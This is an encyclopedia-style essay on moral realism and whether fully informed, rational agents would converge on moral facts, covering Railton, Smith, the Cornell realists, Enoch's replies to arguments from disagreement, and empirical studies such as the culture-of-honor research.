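# Moral realism and persistent disagreement among idealized agents

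## Moral facts, idealized agents and the convergence thesis

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A realist about the wrongness of slavery holds that slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone accepted it, and would still be wrong if everyone came to accept it again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), perhaps the longest-standing argument against this view starts from how widely and deeply people disagree about morality.

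Much moral disagreement need not be a problem for realism. People argue about the death penalty partly because they disagree about whether it deters murder, and such a dispute might end if both sides knew the facts. Disagreement is a harder problem for realism when it persists even though both sides know all the facts and have made no mistakes in reasoning. In the 1980s, several philosophers developed theories on which one side could be right even in that case.

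### What realists claim

Realists have two kinds of opponent. Non-cognitivists think people use a sentence such as "cruelty is wrong" to express an attitude or to influence one another, not to report a fact. Error theorists think the sentence is meant to report a fact, but that there are no facts of that kind, so no such claim is true.

Philosophers define realism in different ways. Sayre-McCord (1986), in *The Many Moral Realisms*, requires only that moral claims, taken literally, are true or false and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) adds "stance-independence", meaning that the facts do not depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, distinguishes semantic, ontological, metaphysical and normative senses of the term. The question about disagreement is substantive only if the definition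 includes stance-independence. Otherwise, a philosopher who thinks acts are right because ideal judges agree that they are would count as a realist, and on that view there would by definition be no moral truth without agreement.

A fact can depend on people's minds and still be independent of opinion. Whether an insult hurts someone depends on that person's mind, but others can still be wrong about it. Peter Railton, whose theory of a person's good is discussed below, holds that value exists only because humans do, and compares facts about what is good for a person to facts about their weight. A person's weight depends partly on what they chose to eat, but thinking they are lighter does not change it. A strict reading of stance-independence would rule out such a theory, since people's tastes partly determine what is good for them. The sensible reading applies stance-independence to principles.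 The principle that a person's good lies in what serves their interests could be true whatever anyone thinks of it, even though interests vary with tastes.

Ethical naturalism is the view that moral facts are natural facts, open to empirical inquiry. The usual toy example is the theory that goodness is pleasure. If that theory were true, psychologists could find out whether a new school timetable did any good by measuring how much pleasure it brought. Many naturalists do not claim that such theories follow from the meaning of "good". They compare them to the discovery that water is H2O, which nobody could have made by thinking about the meaning of "water". On this view, a person can understand both "good" and "pleasure" and still wonder whether they refer to the same thing.

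### Idealized agents

An idealized agent is a person imagined with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, "Lonnie-Plus", who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about Lonnie's body, history and circumstances. According to Railton, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, supposing he were to find himself in Lonnie's place.

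Railton's idealization gives Lonnie-Plus knowledge of facts and laws of nature, and skill at fitting means to ends, but it does not give him better values. This is because Railton uses an instrumental conception of reason, on which reason helps a person achieve their ends but does not determine what those ends are. A cruel man idealized in this way knows much more but may still be cruel. Railton accepts that some people might have interests in things that others find repulsive.

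Other writers idealize differently. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, lists several properties that naturalists have proposed as what value is, including being something that people would prefer under full information and being something that an impartial spectator would approve of. An impartial spectator favors no one, whereas Lonnie-Plus is still concerned with Lonnie. How likely idealized agents are to agree therefore depends a good deal on how they are idealized. If a philosopher stipulates that they judge correctly about right and wrong, they are certain to agree, but the philosopher learns nothing from their agreement. Asking whether idealized agents would agree is informative only if the idealization is limited to non-moral information and reasoning.

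### The convergence thesis

The convergence thesis holds that if moral realism is true, idealized agents would agree about morality. It matters because it implies that if idealized agents would not agree, moral realism is false. A realist who accepts the thesis therefore has to predict agreement, while one who rejects it does not. But agreement would not establish realism, since a shared human psychology might lead everyone to the same attitudes without moral facts playing any role.

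This brief statement of the thesis leaves open which agents have to agree and about how much. The thesis is far more demanding if it covers all possible rational beings rather than only idealized humans, and more demanding if it requires agreement on every moral question rather than on most. Railton thinks nobody can know in advance whether every moral judgment is either true or false. If some are indeterminate, neither definitely true nor definitely false, a realist has no reason to expect idealized agents to converge on them.

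The thesis also makes no prediction about actual people. Railton observes that nobody, to his knowledge, has used the persistence of cultures that reject the scientific world view as an argument against realism in science, and he denies that moral realists need to show a worldwide consensus. This is a fair answer to the objection that people have disagreed about morality throughout history, but it doesn't refute the convergence thesis, because the people in those cultures, like everyone else, are not fully informed. The thesis is appealing because a fact that no amount of information or reasoning could bring people to accept seems odd. One reason to doubt it is Sayre-McCord's observation that rational scientists, too, can weigh the same considerations differently.

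### Three roles for agreement

Agreement among idealized agents might make moral claims true, follow from their truth, or be evidence of their truth. A case from physics, adapted from a footnote of Railton's, shows how these possibilities differ. If the laws of physics give a sample of uranium a one-fifth probability of decaying at a certain rate, anyone ideally informed about the laws and the sample would be one-fifth confident that it will decay at that rate. Two such people would therefore agree, and their agreement would follow from the physics.

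Agreement among informed people does not make the probability one fifth. The objective probability explains why an informed person would choose that figure, and cannot itself be explained by that choice. Physicists' agreement does settle the choice of units. One decay per second is one becquerel because physicists decided to use the word that way.

Whether agreement is evidence for a claim is a separate question. Actual physicists lack ideal information, so they count decays. If three laboratories with separately built counters get the same figure, that is a good reason to believe it. If all three borrowed the same faulty counter, they would also agree, but they would all be wrong. Agreement (*A*) supports a claim only so far as it is more likely when the claim is true (*T*) than when it is false, so P(*A* | *T*) must be greater than P(*A* | not-*T*). With one faulty counter, the two probabilities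 are about equal, and the second and third reports add nothing to the first.

A philosopher can treat agreement as what makes moral claims true by holding that an act is right *because* idealized agents would all approve of it. Sayre-McCord describes an old contrast between realism and idealism, which differ over whether somebody's mind figures in what makes a claim true. Frank Jackson, a naturalist, comes close to treating agreement this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes moral words to refer to whatever fits the moral theory that people would reach after removing their inconsistencies and debating their differences. Jackson concedes that relativism would follow if the debate never brought them to agree, but he hopes that they would agree.

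The convergence thesis gives agreement the second role, which requires both that moral facts exist and that idealized agents can recognize them. In the uranium case, recognition is nearly automatic because full information includes the laws from which the answer follows. In ethics, an agent could know every natural fact about who gains and who suffers under some arrangement and still not accept that those facts amount to its being wrong, much as a chemist could know all about H2O and not know that it is what other people call water. This is a problem even for a naturalist who argues that a fully informed agent already has the moral facts because they are natural facts.

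Agreement among idealized agents can be evidence about moral realism even if the convergence thesis is false. If moral facts would make agreement among fully informed agents likely but not certain, lasting disagreement among them would count against realism to some degree. A realist who refutes the convergence thesis therefore defeats a deductive argument against realism but may still have to answer a probabilistic one. Agreement also matters as evidence in proposals about extrapolated volition, meaning what a person would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that humanity's extrapolated wishes should guide AI wherever they cohere. Whether that coherence is a sign that the wishes are right, as people sometimes assume, depends on what would have produced it.

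### Three things called disagreement

In Railton's example, Tad is as dehydrated as Lonnie, but he wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. The two men want different things, but so far none of their beliefs contradict each other. If we extend the example so that Lonnie learns he is dehydrated and the shop has only one bottle of water left, both men want the bottle and only one can have it. Information has brought their desires into conflict, since Lonnie would have left the water to Tad if he hadn't learned what was wrong with him. They may still agree on every fact about the bottle, including who needs it more.

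If Tad were badly underfed instead of dehydrated, milk would be good for him and bad for Lonnie. Railton calls this kind of goodness relational because it is always goodness for someone. What is good can therefore differ between people without being a matter of opinion. Lonnie-Plus and Tad-Plus would want different drinks for their ordinary selves, but they would not disagree, because both would accept that water is good for Lonnie and milk is good for Tad.

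In the earlier case of two thirsty men and one bottle of water, Tad reached the shop first and Lonnie is sicker. Lonnie says that Tad has an obligation to give him the water, and Tad says that he has none. These moral beliefs cannot both be true. Realists usually say that only a contradiction of this sort is a disagreement, and that anything else is mere difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the non-cognitivists' reply that people can also disagree without contradicting each other, and adds that realists cannot simply dismiss it.

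Much of the argument over realism depends on which of these a writer means. The convergence thesis is about moral beliefs. Even if fully informed people would want different things, or different lives would suit them, it doesn't follow that they would hold conflicting moral beliefs. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that anyone who judges an act to be right must want to do it. Railton rejects this premise. He thinks a person can grant that their conduct is unjust and not care.

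### The Cornell realists and Railton

Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink developed the position now called Cornell realism while working or studying at Cornell University. Lenman, in *Science, Ethics and Observation* (2013), calls Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) its "classic manifesto". Boyd starts from scientific realism, the doctrine that scientific theories are attempts to describe real phenomena and that ordinary scientific methods reliably produce knowledge of them. The Cornell realists want to say much the same about ethics. In *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022), Brogaard and Slote, who think the position fails, summarize it in three claims: moral properties are natural kinds; they are identical to, or at least fixed by, properties that can be described by their function; and those properties causally regulate how people use moral words.

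The three Cornell philosophers call themselves non-reductive naturalists, which can mislead, because Sturgeon accepted that moral facts are nothing but natural facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that this implies anyone can define moral terms in non-moral vocabulary.

Railton is also a naturalist, but he is more willing to reduce moral properties to natural ones. He says they "may be reducible" and defines a person's good and moral rightness in naturalistic terms. Philosophers usually distinguish him from the Cornell realists for that reason, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the people who developed Cornell realism. For the convergence thesis, this classification matters less than his use of idealized agents. Facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear liquids good for him, and Railton identifies those facts by what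 Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want. The Cornell realists identify goodness by its causes and effects, without appealing to an idealized agent. A discovery about what fully informed people would want for themselves would therefore bear directly on Railton's account of a person's good, but it would bear on Boyd's or Sturgeon's account of goodness only with further argument.

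## The argument that realism requires agreement among the fully informed

The convergence thesis becomes an argument against moral realism when someone adds that idealized agents would not all agree:

1. If there are moral facts, fully informed and rational agents would agree about them.
2. Some moral disagreements would survive full information and faultless reasoning.
3. So there are no moral facts.

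In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis calls a disagreement that would survive in this way "deep". He suggests that people might disagree deeply about whether the death penalty is immoral even if it deters murder, or about whether it is wrong to eat animals that die instantly and painlessly.

That there are no moral facts at all is a strong conclusion to draw from the survival of some disagreements. Suppose idealized agents would argue forever about eating animals but would all condemn torturing a child for fun. If premise 1 means that they would all accept every moral fact, their disagreement shows only that there is no moral fact about eating animals, and a realist needs only some moral facts. To reach the full conclusion, an anti-realist must either claim that a single lasting dispute would rule out every moral fact, which is hard to believe, or strengthen premise 2 to cover nearly every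 moral question that matters. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, makes much the same demand of anti-realists who argue from disagreements that reason cannot resolve.

Premise 2 is about what could happen, so it might be true even if everyone actually agreed. Enoch adds that such a premise contains a judgment about rationality. Anyone who says that two people could disagree about abortion without either being irrational is saying that both views can be rational. Studies of whether better-informed people still disagree can make this judgment more or less plausible but cannot establish it by themselves.

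### Why realists have accepted premise 1

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) lists thirteen philosophers who have argued that fundamental moral disagreement would refute realism. Some, such as the error theorist J. L. Mackie, think realism is false anyway. But the list also includes the Cornell realist Sturgeon and Derek Parfit, who both defend objective moral truth.

The premise is attractive because disagreement usually indicates a fault in one of the parties. In an example of Enoch's, one person sees an object as square and another sees it as rectangular, and we assume from the disagreement alone that one of them has poor eyesight or is standing too far away. If neither party to a moral dispute has overlooked evidence or made an error in reasoning, it is tempting to conclude that there is no moral fact for either of them to have missed.

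A realist may also accept the premise because they want moral facts to be knowable. Realism treats moral argument as an attempt to find something out, but that would be little comfort if nobody could succeed. Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, therefore includes in realism the claim that responsible reflection would justify many of our moral beliefs. He quotes a realist who says that the position has "about zero appeal" without moral knowledge. This gives a realist good reason to hold that some people can discover moral facts, but much weaker reason to hold that everyone who reasons well would discover the same ones.

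### Michael Smith's convergence claim

Michael Smith accepted premise 1 because of his view of what a reason is. *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent: that morality is objective, that moral judgment is necessarily connected to motivation, and that, as Hume thought, motivation requires a desire as well as a belief. If a moral judgment is just a belief about an objective matter, it is unclear how it could motivate anyone.

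Smith distinguishes motivating reasons, which explain an action, from normative reasons, which justify it. Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveler, drinks milk because he craves it, and this craving is part of his motivating reason. His normative reason depends on what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational. This is close to Railton's Lonnie-Plus, but Smith expects more of reason than Railton does. According to Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, Smith's fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes revising desires to make them more coherent and unified. For example, someone who wants only their friends to flourish, but can find no relevant difference between friends and strangers, might come to want everyone to flourish.

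If reasons depended only on each person's own idealized desires, two fully rational people could have opposite reasons, and Smith thought that morality would then be relative. He therefore held that something is desirable only if all fully rational agents would want it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains why this has to mean all possible agents. Suppose every actual person wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree only because they happened to share a desire, and in a world where everyone wanted something else, the moral facts would be different. Smith wanted reason to produce the agreement whatever people started out wanting. Hubin reports that Smith also accepted that if reason would not produce this agreement, nobody has any normative reasons.

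This requirement is very strong. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal*, a paper on Smith's theory, points out that it demands unanimity, so a single fully rational person with no desire to act morally would cast doubt on all moral facts. The successful criminal in one of Gilbert Harman's arguments may be such a person.

Hubin doubts that rational agents would agree even about more basic things. He imagines one person who wants others to flourish and another who wants them to suffer and die. Both want these things for their own sake. He thinks that correcting their beliefs and making each person's desires more coherent would never bring them to agree. Idealization might also push people apart. Two people who disagree slightly about income tax could learn more, deliberate well, and end up as a radical egalitarian and a supporter of laissez-faire. There may even be more than one equally coherent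 way to revise a single person's desires, much as different theories can fit the same observations. Then there is no single answer to what that person would want if fully rational.

Smith now concedes that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each take full account of the other's arguments. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon becomes a contractualist and derives right and wrong from principles that people could agree on. One of them may have started from bad premises, but Smith could say which one only if he already knew what is desirable, and he had hoped to establish that from the agreement of ideal reasoners.

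Smith has since tried to reach a similar conclusion from the nature of agency. An agent pursues ends by taking means to them, so some agents are better at being agents than others, and the best ones do what they have most reason to do in almost any circumstances. Other agents can prevent this by interfering, and so can an agent's own later desires. Smith infers that ideal agents want everyone to be able to learn and to pursue their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone who does. Life may be more secure among neighbors who don't interfere, but a skeptic can ask why this gives a powerful agent a reason to leave weaker ones alone. Smith answers that power is fragile, because the agent would not have it in slightly different circumstances. This explains why the agent should want others not to interfere, but it less clearly explains why the agent should not interfere with them.

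Smith's difficulties do not affect every kind of realism. Premise 1 is true on his 1994 theory because he takes agreement among rational agents to be part of what makes something desirable. Horn's definition of realism would exclude that theory, because under the definition moral truth cannot depend on the attitudes of any agents, even hypothetical ones. A realist who doesn't tie moral facts to desires can also say that Hubin's two people need not disagree about morality. The one who wants others to suffer may correctly believe that it is wrong to hurt them. Smith himself grants that realism without convergence is possible. He thinks it is unavailable only to people who, like him, are realists because they think morality gives every agent reasons regardless of what the agent wants.

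### What "fully informed" includes

In *Moral Realism without Convergence*, McGrath (2010) rejects the substantive version of premise 1. She argues that we have no reason to believe it, although prominent realists have accepted it, and that realists are committed only to trivial convergence claims.

One such trivial claim results if "fully informed" includes knowing the moral facts. If slavery is wrong, agents who know every fact know that it is wrong, so they agree about it. A realist can accept premise 1 on this reading. But premise 2 then requires two people who know every moral fact and still disagree about morality, and no realist will grant that such people could exist. Davis leaves the disputed moral truth out of the relevant information partly because including it would rule out deep disagreement by definition.

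If "fully informed" covers only non-moral facts, premise 2 is much easier to believe, but premise 1 is no longer obvious. Enoch points out that scientists might still disagree after correcting all their non-scientific mistakes, and that this would not be an argument against realism in science. For example, two people who knew everything except medicine could disagree about what causes malaria, but we would not conclude from this that malaria has no cause.

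The comparison with the doctors is a little unfair to the anti-realist, though. Doctors who know no medicine know nothing about the malaria parasite, but they could work out the cause of the disease if they knew where every parasite was and what it did. Idealized agents are in this better position because they know every non-moral fact. Brink (1984), in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, says that moral facts can supervene on non-moral ones, which means that two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. We might therefore expect people who know everything the moral facts depend on, and who reason perfectly, to reach the same answer.

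Fully informed agents may still lack a principle that takes them from the non-moral facts to the moral facts. Suppose two agents know exactly how much the animals on a farm suffer and how much people enjoy the meat. One thinks animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and the other thinks it matters less. Each of these principles is a moral claim, so complete non-moral information does not include it. Logic does not settle which is right, because both are consistent. Premise 1 therefore needs an argument that faultless reasoners would find the right principle, since the existence of a right principle doesn't guarantee that they would.

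Enoch finds the same difficulty in the word "rational". If people count as rational so long as they are consistent, then rational people can disagree about morality, but they can also disagree about physics, where plenty of crazy views are consistent. If any mistake at all makes a person irrational, a realist will say that every real moral dispute has an irrational party. Enoch looks for a standard between these two, and asks whether people could disagree without any "cognitive shortcoming", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Bad logic and missing evidence are the standard examples of such shortcomings.

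Enoch thinks a realist can reject premise 2, without disputing premise 1, by denying that fully informed people could disagree. Suppose Joan and John, both careful and intelligent, do the same long calculation and get different answers. You would conclude that one of them had made a mistake, even if nobody could find it, because you already believe that a calculation has only one right answer. Enoch says a realist can reason the same way about Dan and Dana, who disagree about whether the state should criminalize certain drugs, and take their disagreement as evidence that at least one of them is mistaken.

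Enoch's reply needs the two cases to be more alike than they are. People who check each other's calculations usually find the mistake, which is a good reason to think there is one to find. They have had much less success when checking each other's moral arguments. Enoch also admits that his reply works only for someone who already accepts realism. He grants that for a person with no view either way, a dispute in which neither side seems to be at fault is some evidence against realism.

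### Disputes that a realist can leave unsettled

In a 1984 article, Brink replies to Mackie's argument that the best explanation of moral disagreement is that there are no moral facts. Brink answers that coherentist reasoning, which justifies a belief by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, can in principle resolve genuine moral disputes. His answer looks optimistic in light of Shinger and Shcanlon, who have each made their beliefs fit together and still disagree. Coherentist reasoning starts from a person's own beliefs, so people whose starting beliefs differ enough may reach different conclusions.

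A Cornell realist doesn't need this optimism. If moral truth is independent of what anyone thinks, it is also independent of what ideal inquirers would think. Their failure to agree on a claim might be a reason to doubt the claim, but could not make it false. In the uranium case, informed people agreed because of the physics and their grasp of it. Without that grasp they might not have agreed, but the uranium would have decayed at the same rate. Brink himself later became noncommittal. Enoch reports that in a 2001 article Brink saw no good reason to believe either that irresolvable moral disagreement is possible or that it is impossible.

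A realist can also explain different disputes in different ways, as Enoch thinks Brink did in his 1989 book, *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*. Some apparently moral disputes are really about nonmoral facts. People who treat their dead differently, for example, may disagree only about what happens after death. Many of the rest have ordinary explanations, such as bias or carelessness. If a few remain, they may need no special explanation, since people disagree about most things.

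Some of the remaining questions may have no definite answer, in which case realism gives no reason to expect agreement. Enoch warns against relying on this too much. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then someone who says it definitely is and someone who says it definitely is not are both wrong, so the realist has two mistakes to explain instead of one. And if most important controversies are indeterminate, few moral facts are left for a realist to believe in.

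### Enoch's ten arguments

Enoch counts ten arguments from disagreement, though philosophers often speak as if there were only one. He thinks people find disagreement so threatening to realism partly because they conflate several of these arguments.

| How the argument goes | Enoch's verdict |
|---|---|
| It is arrogant to call other cultures wrong, so none of them is wrong. | Confuses reasons for acting with reasons for believing |
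| The ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, so there is no truth about it. | Does not follow, since the Greeks may have been mistaken |
| Moral truths would be self-evident, so nobody would dispute them. | Realists can deny that they are self-evident |
| The best explanation of moral disagreement is that opinions reflect ways of life, not facts. | Has some force, but realists have good rival explanations |
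| Agreement would support realism, and there is too little of it. | Removes one support for realism and leaves others |
| People who disagree enough mean different things by "wrong". | A real problem about moral language, but not mainly about disagreement |
| People have duties only if they could be motivated to fulfill them, and motivations differ. | Assumes a link with motivation that realists can reject |
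| There is no method for settling moral disputes. | Either false or harmless, depending on what "method" means |
| Fully rational people could disagree. | Begs the question against realists |
| Nobody could know who is right. | A serious challenge, but one that arises without disagreement |

The three-premise argument is closest to the ninth of these arguments. The fourth, Mackie's, starts from actual disagreement, and Enoch's preferred reply is that self-interest can explain that disagreement. For example, Peter Singer and Peter Unger think people should give almost all their money to famine relief. If they are right, self-interest could explain why hardly anyone believes them, since anyone who did would have to either give up nearly everything or admit to being a terrible person. Enoch suggests that mathematicians disagree less because accepting a theorem rarely threatens anyone's way of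 life.

Self-interest explains a good deal of the moral disagreement among actual people, but letting it distort a belief is an error of reasoning, and idealized agents don't make such errors. A realist who blames self-interest for most moral disagreement should therefore expect most of it to disappear under idealization, and would need another explanation if it didn't.

Enoch also suspects that many of these arguments are self-defeating. Intelligent and well-informed philosophers disagree about whether the argument from disagreement is sound. If lasting disagreement among such people shows that there is no fact of the matter, then there is no fact about whether the argument is sound. An anti-realist could reply that moral disagreement differs from philosophical disagreement in some relevant way, but Enoch doubts that anyone can say what the difference is.

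He defends a realism on which moral facts are not natural facts, and he thinks naturalists can also use most of his replies. He is less hopeful about Boyd's and Sturgeon's theories, which he thinks rely on too much optimism about moral disagreement. Realists who give up convergence also have to explain how people who would never agree can be talking about the same thing, a problem that *Normative realism* takes up.

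### Disagreement and moral knowledge

Someone who rejects premise 1 can say that there is a fact about eating animals even if idealized agents would never agree on it. But one can then fairly ask how anyone could know that fact. According to Enoch, Don Loeb's *Moral Realism and the Argument from Disagreement* (1998) treats the traditional argument from disagreement as a challenge of this kind. If realists cannot explain how people could find out who is right in a lasting dispute, their view seems to make moral knowledge impossible.

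This is a problem even for the person who is right. Suppose Dana is right about drugs and Dan is wrong. They have the same evidence and seem to reason equally well, and Dana cannot point to anything she has noticed that Dan has missed. Her belief is true, but apparently only by luck, in which case it is not knowledge.

Refuting premise 1 does not help Dana, because she is already right about the moral fact. One can reject that premise and still be a skeptic about many moral questions. McGrath thinks realism does not require any substantive convergence, but she has argued from disagreement that our beliefs about controversial moral issues are not knowledge. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replies that she has not adequately supported her key premise and that there is good reason to think it false. Horn rejects several popular arguments from disagreement to anti-realism, but he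 argues that a certain kind of moral disagreement would prevent us from having justified beliefs about objective moral facts.

One reply is that Dana can have good reasons for her view without being able to convince Dan. Enoch, who finds a similar point in Brink's 1989 book, notes that philosophers say this about skeptics in general. Perhaps no argument would persuade a determined skeptic that the external world exists, but people can still be justified in believing that it does. The comparison is limited because Dan, unlike the skeptic, has a definite opposing view and seems as likely to be right as Dana is. She needs some reason to trust her judgment over his besides the fact that she disagrees with him.

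Enoch's main response is that the underlying problem for realists is to explain why people's moral beliefs would match moral facts that are independent of what people think. Realists would have to explain this even if everyone agreed. He considers this the most serious challenge to his own kind of realism. Disagreement makes the match harder to explain because it rules out some explanations. For example, a realist cannot say that moral truths are self-evident to anyone who understands them if thoughtful people who understand them go on disputing them. Naturalists may find the match easier to explain, because natural facts can affect what people believe.

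Even if the skeptical argument works, it applies only to questions on which disagreement would persist. Someone who accepts the argument about eating animals can still claim to know that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. How much moral knowledge a realist stands to lose therefore depends on which disputes would end if the people involved knew more.

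## Evidence on whether better-informed people still disagree

Nobody can observe idealized agents, so the nearest thing to evidence about them is actual disputes in which neither side seems to lack information or to reason badly. The more common such disputes are, the more plausible it is that some moral disagreement would survive full information, which is the second premise of the three-premise argument.

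The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a dispute of this kind among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published his findings in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and tied them to strings to play with, and the birds seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Brandt tried hard to trace this attitude to some factual belief. But his informants did not believe that animals are insensitive to pain or that animals are rewarded in an afterlife for suffering. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

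Brandt could rule out only the factual beliefs he thought to ask about. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that practices have meanings specific to their culture, so an outsider cannot be sure that the two sides are talking about the same thing. If that objection works, it also prevents realists from using such studies to show that cultures agree.

### The culture of honor

In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias made a widely discussed case for lasting moral disagreement, using research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on white Americans in the North and South. Nisbett and Cohen think the South has a "culture of honor", in which a man must answer an insult or look weak. They trace it to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where herds were easy to steal and the law gave little protection, so a reputation for violence was useful to a man.

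For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of employers letters from an invented 27-year-old man looking for work. In one version, he had been convicted of manslaughter for killing a man in a fight, after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies assessed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but the two groups did not differ in how they treated the thief. Companies in the West, which also has a frontier history, were more understanding of the killer than northern ones too.

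The theft letter shows that southern employers were not simply kinder to anyone with a criminal record. But an employer can forgive a killing and still think it was wrong. Reasons like this lead Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, to doubt that the honor studies reveal any moral disagreement.

Attitude surveys come closer to measuring moral judgments. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, by Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, summarizes surveys in which southern white men were no more likely than others to endorse general statements in favor of violence, but were more likely to approve of a man punching a drunken stranger who had bumped into him and his wife.

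The same paper describes three experiments on white male students at the University of Michigan. A confederate bumped into some of the students in a corridor and called them an "asshole", while a control group walked past undisturbed. In the first experiment, 83 students then finished a story in which a man tries to kiss someone else's fiancée. In the second, the researchers measured cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which they associate with aggression and dominance, in the saliva of 173 students.

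| Result | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with injury or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In the third experiment, with 148 students, a second confederate, six feet three and 250 pounds, walked straight at the student down a corridor too narrow for two people to pass. Southerners who had just been insulted stepped aside when he was 37 inches away on average, while southerners who had not been insulted did so at 108 inches. Northerners stepped aside at about the same distance whether or not they had been insulted.

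The insult did not affect every measure. For example, it did not make southerners more likely to see hostility in neutral faces or to volunteer for stronger electric shocks. The students came from well-off families, and the southerners had left the South to study. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a representative sample would show larger differences.

These experiments are good evidence that the two groups react differently to insults, but they don't show that the groups hold different moral beliefs. A student might refuse to step aside and think afterwards that he had behaved badly. The surveys therefore matter more for the argument about realism, even though the hormone results are more striking.

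### Whether the dispute rests on facts

Boyd predicted that agreement on nonmoral issues would end almost all ordinary moral disputes. Doris and his colleagues find it hard to imagine what factual agreement could end the dispute between northerners and southerners over violent responses to insults. Both groups presumably agree that the killer's rival had insulted him, and that "asshole" is an insult. In the third Michigan experiment, the two groups of students also had similar family incomes, school grades and test scores, so the difference is hard to explain by southerners knowing less in general.

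Doris and his colleagues also reject self-interest and irrationality as explanations. Self-interest seems not to explain the letters, since a southern employer gains nothing by sympathizing with a stranger from Michigan. Before attributing the disagreement to irrationality, they ask for evidence of some cognitive impairment apart from the disputed values. Otherwise a northerner could call southerners irrational merely because they care about honor.

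They may have dismissed factual disagreement too quickly. In the third experiment, some students received the insult in front of a witness and later guessed what he thought of them. Southerners expected him to think them less manly, while northerners hardly changed their guesses, so the two groups differed in a factual belief. A man who thinks that an unanswered insult will ruin his reputation has a reason to retaliate that other men lack, even if they share his moral principles. In herding country, he may well have been right. To find out whether the disagreement is also moral, one would have to ask southerners whether they would still approve of retaliation if nobody would think less of a man for walking away.

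Doris and his colleagues concede that southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence their culture of honor causes. But they think southerners might also decide that honor is worth the violence, and that it is up to realists to show otherwise.

In another study, Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a town where a riot will kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. The authorities do not know who did it, so they frame an innocent man. Fitzpatrick reports in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* that the American students tended to call this wrong and the Chinese students tended to call it right. When asked directly about the facts, the two groups gave similar answers about whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riot would cause suffering.

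This is better evidence than the letters, because the students judged the act itself and the researchers checked some of their factual beliefs. But the data were unpublished, and the students may have differed about other facts, such as whether the townspeople would eventually learn the truth. Fitzpatrick also points out that the Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests they thought it was bad for him to lose his liberty. The two groups may therefore have had the same values but weighed them differently. Fitzpatrick thinks such a disagreement is arguably less of a problem for realism. Even so, if there is a fact about whether framing the man was right, at least one group is wrong about it.

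Fraser and Hauser prefer an example from the Mexican state of Chiapas. Rural Mayan people there do not judge harmful actions to be worse than equally harmful failures to act, but urban Mayan people nearby and Western internet users do. A 2016 study of ten societies found a similar split over intentions. Whether a person had meant to do harm mattered a great deal in some societies, including both Western ones, and little or not at all in others. These studies measured moral judgments rather than forgiveness, but they do not show whether people would stand by their judgments after thinking about them.

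### Fitzpatrick's reply

Fitzpatrick's main objection is that the people in these studies were reporting intuitions they had never examined, not that their disputes rest on hidden factual disagreements. He draws on a psychological model that Stich, one of Doris's collaborators, developed with Chandra Sripada. In this model, children unconsciously absorb the norms of those around them, and adults apply these norms quickly and emotionally, often without being able to state them.

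Many realists, including Boyd and Brink, think people discover moral facts slowly, through reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the judgments they are confident in, looks for principles that explain them, and revises both until they fit each other and the person's other beliefs. An employer who feels sympathy for a man who killed over an insult has only made the kind of judgment the method starts with. Fitzpatrick therefore thinks Doris and his colleagues have "more work to do" before they can use such judgments against realists who predict convergence. He does not claim that the disagreements would disappear.

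Doris and Plakias argued in 2008 that different cultures probably also disagree about how to reason morally, and that a realist needs an argument for preferring one method. Fitzpatrick answers that realists never predicted that people would agree regardless of their method, just as realists about science do not expect astrologers to agree with scientists. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the realist's prediction difficult to test, since Fitzpatrick also thinks that hardly anyone uses reflective equilibrium in ordinary life.

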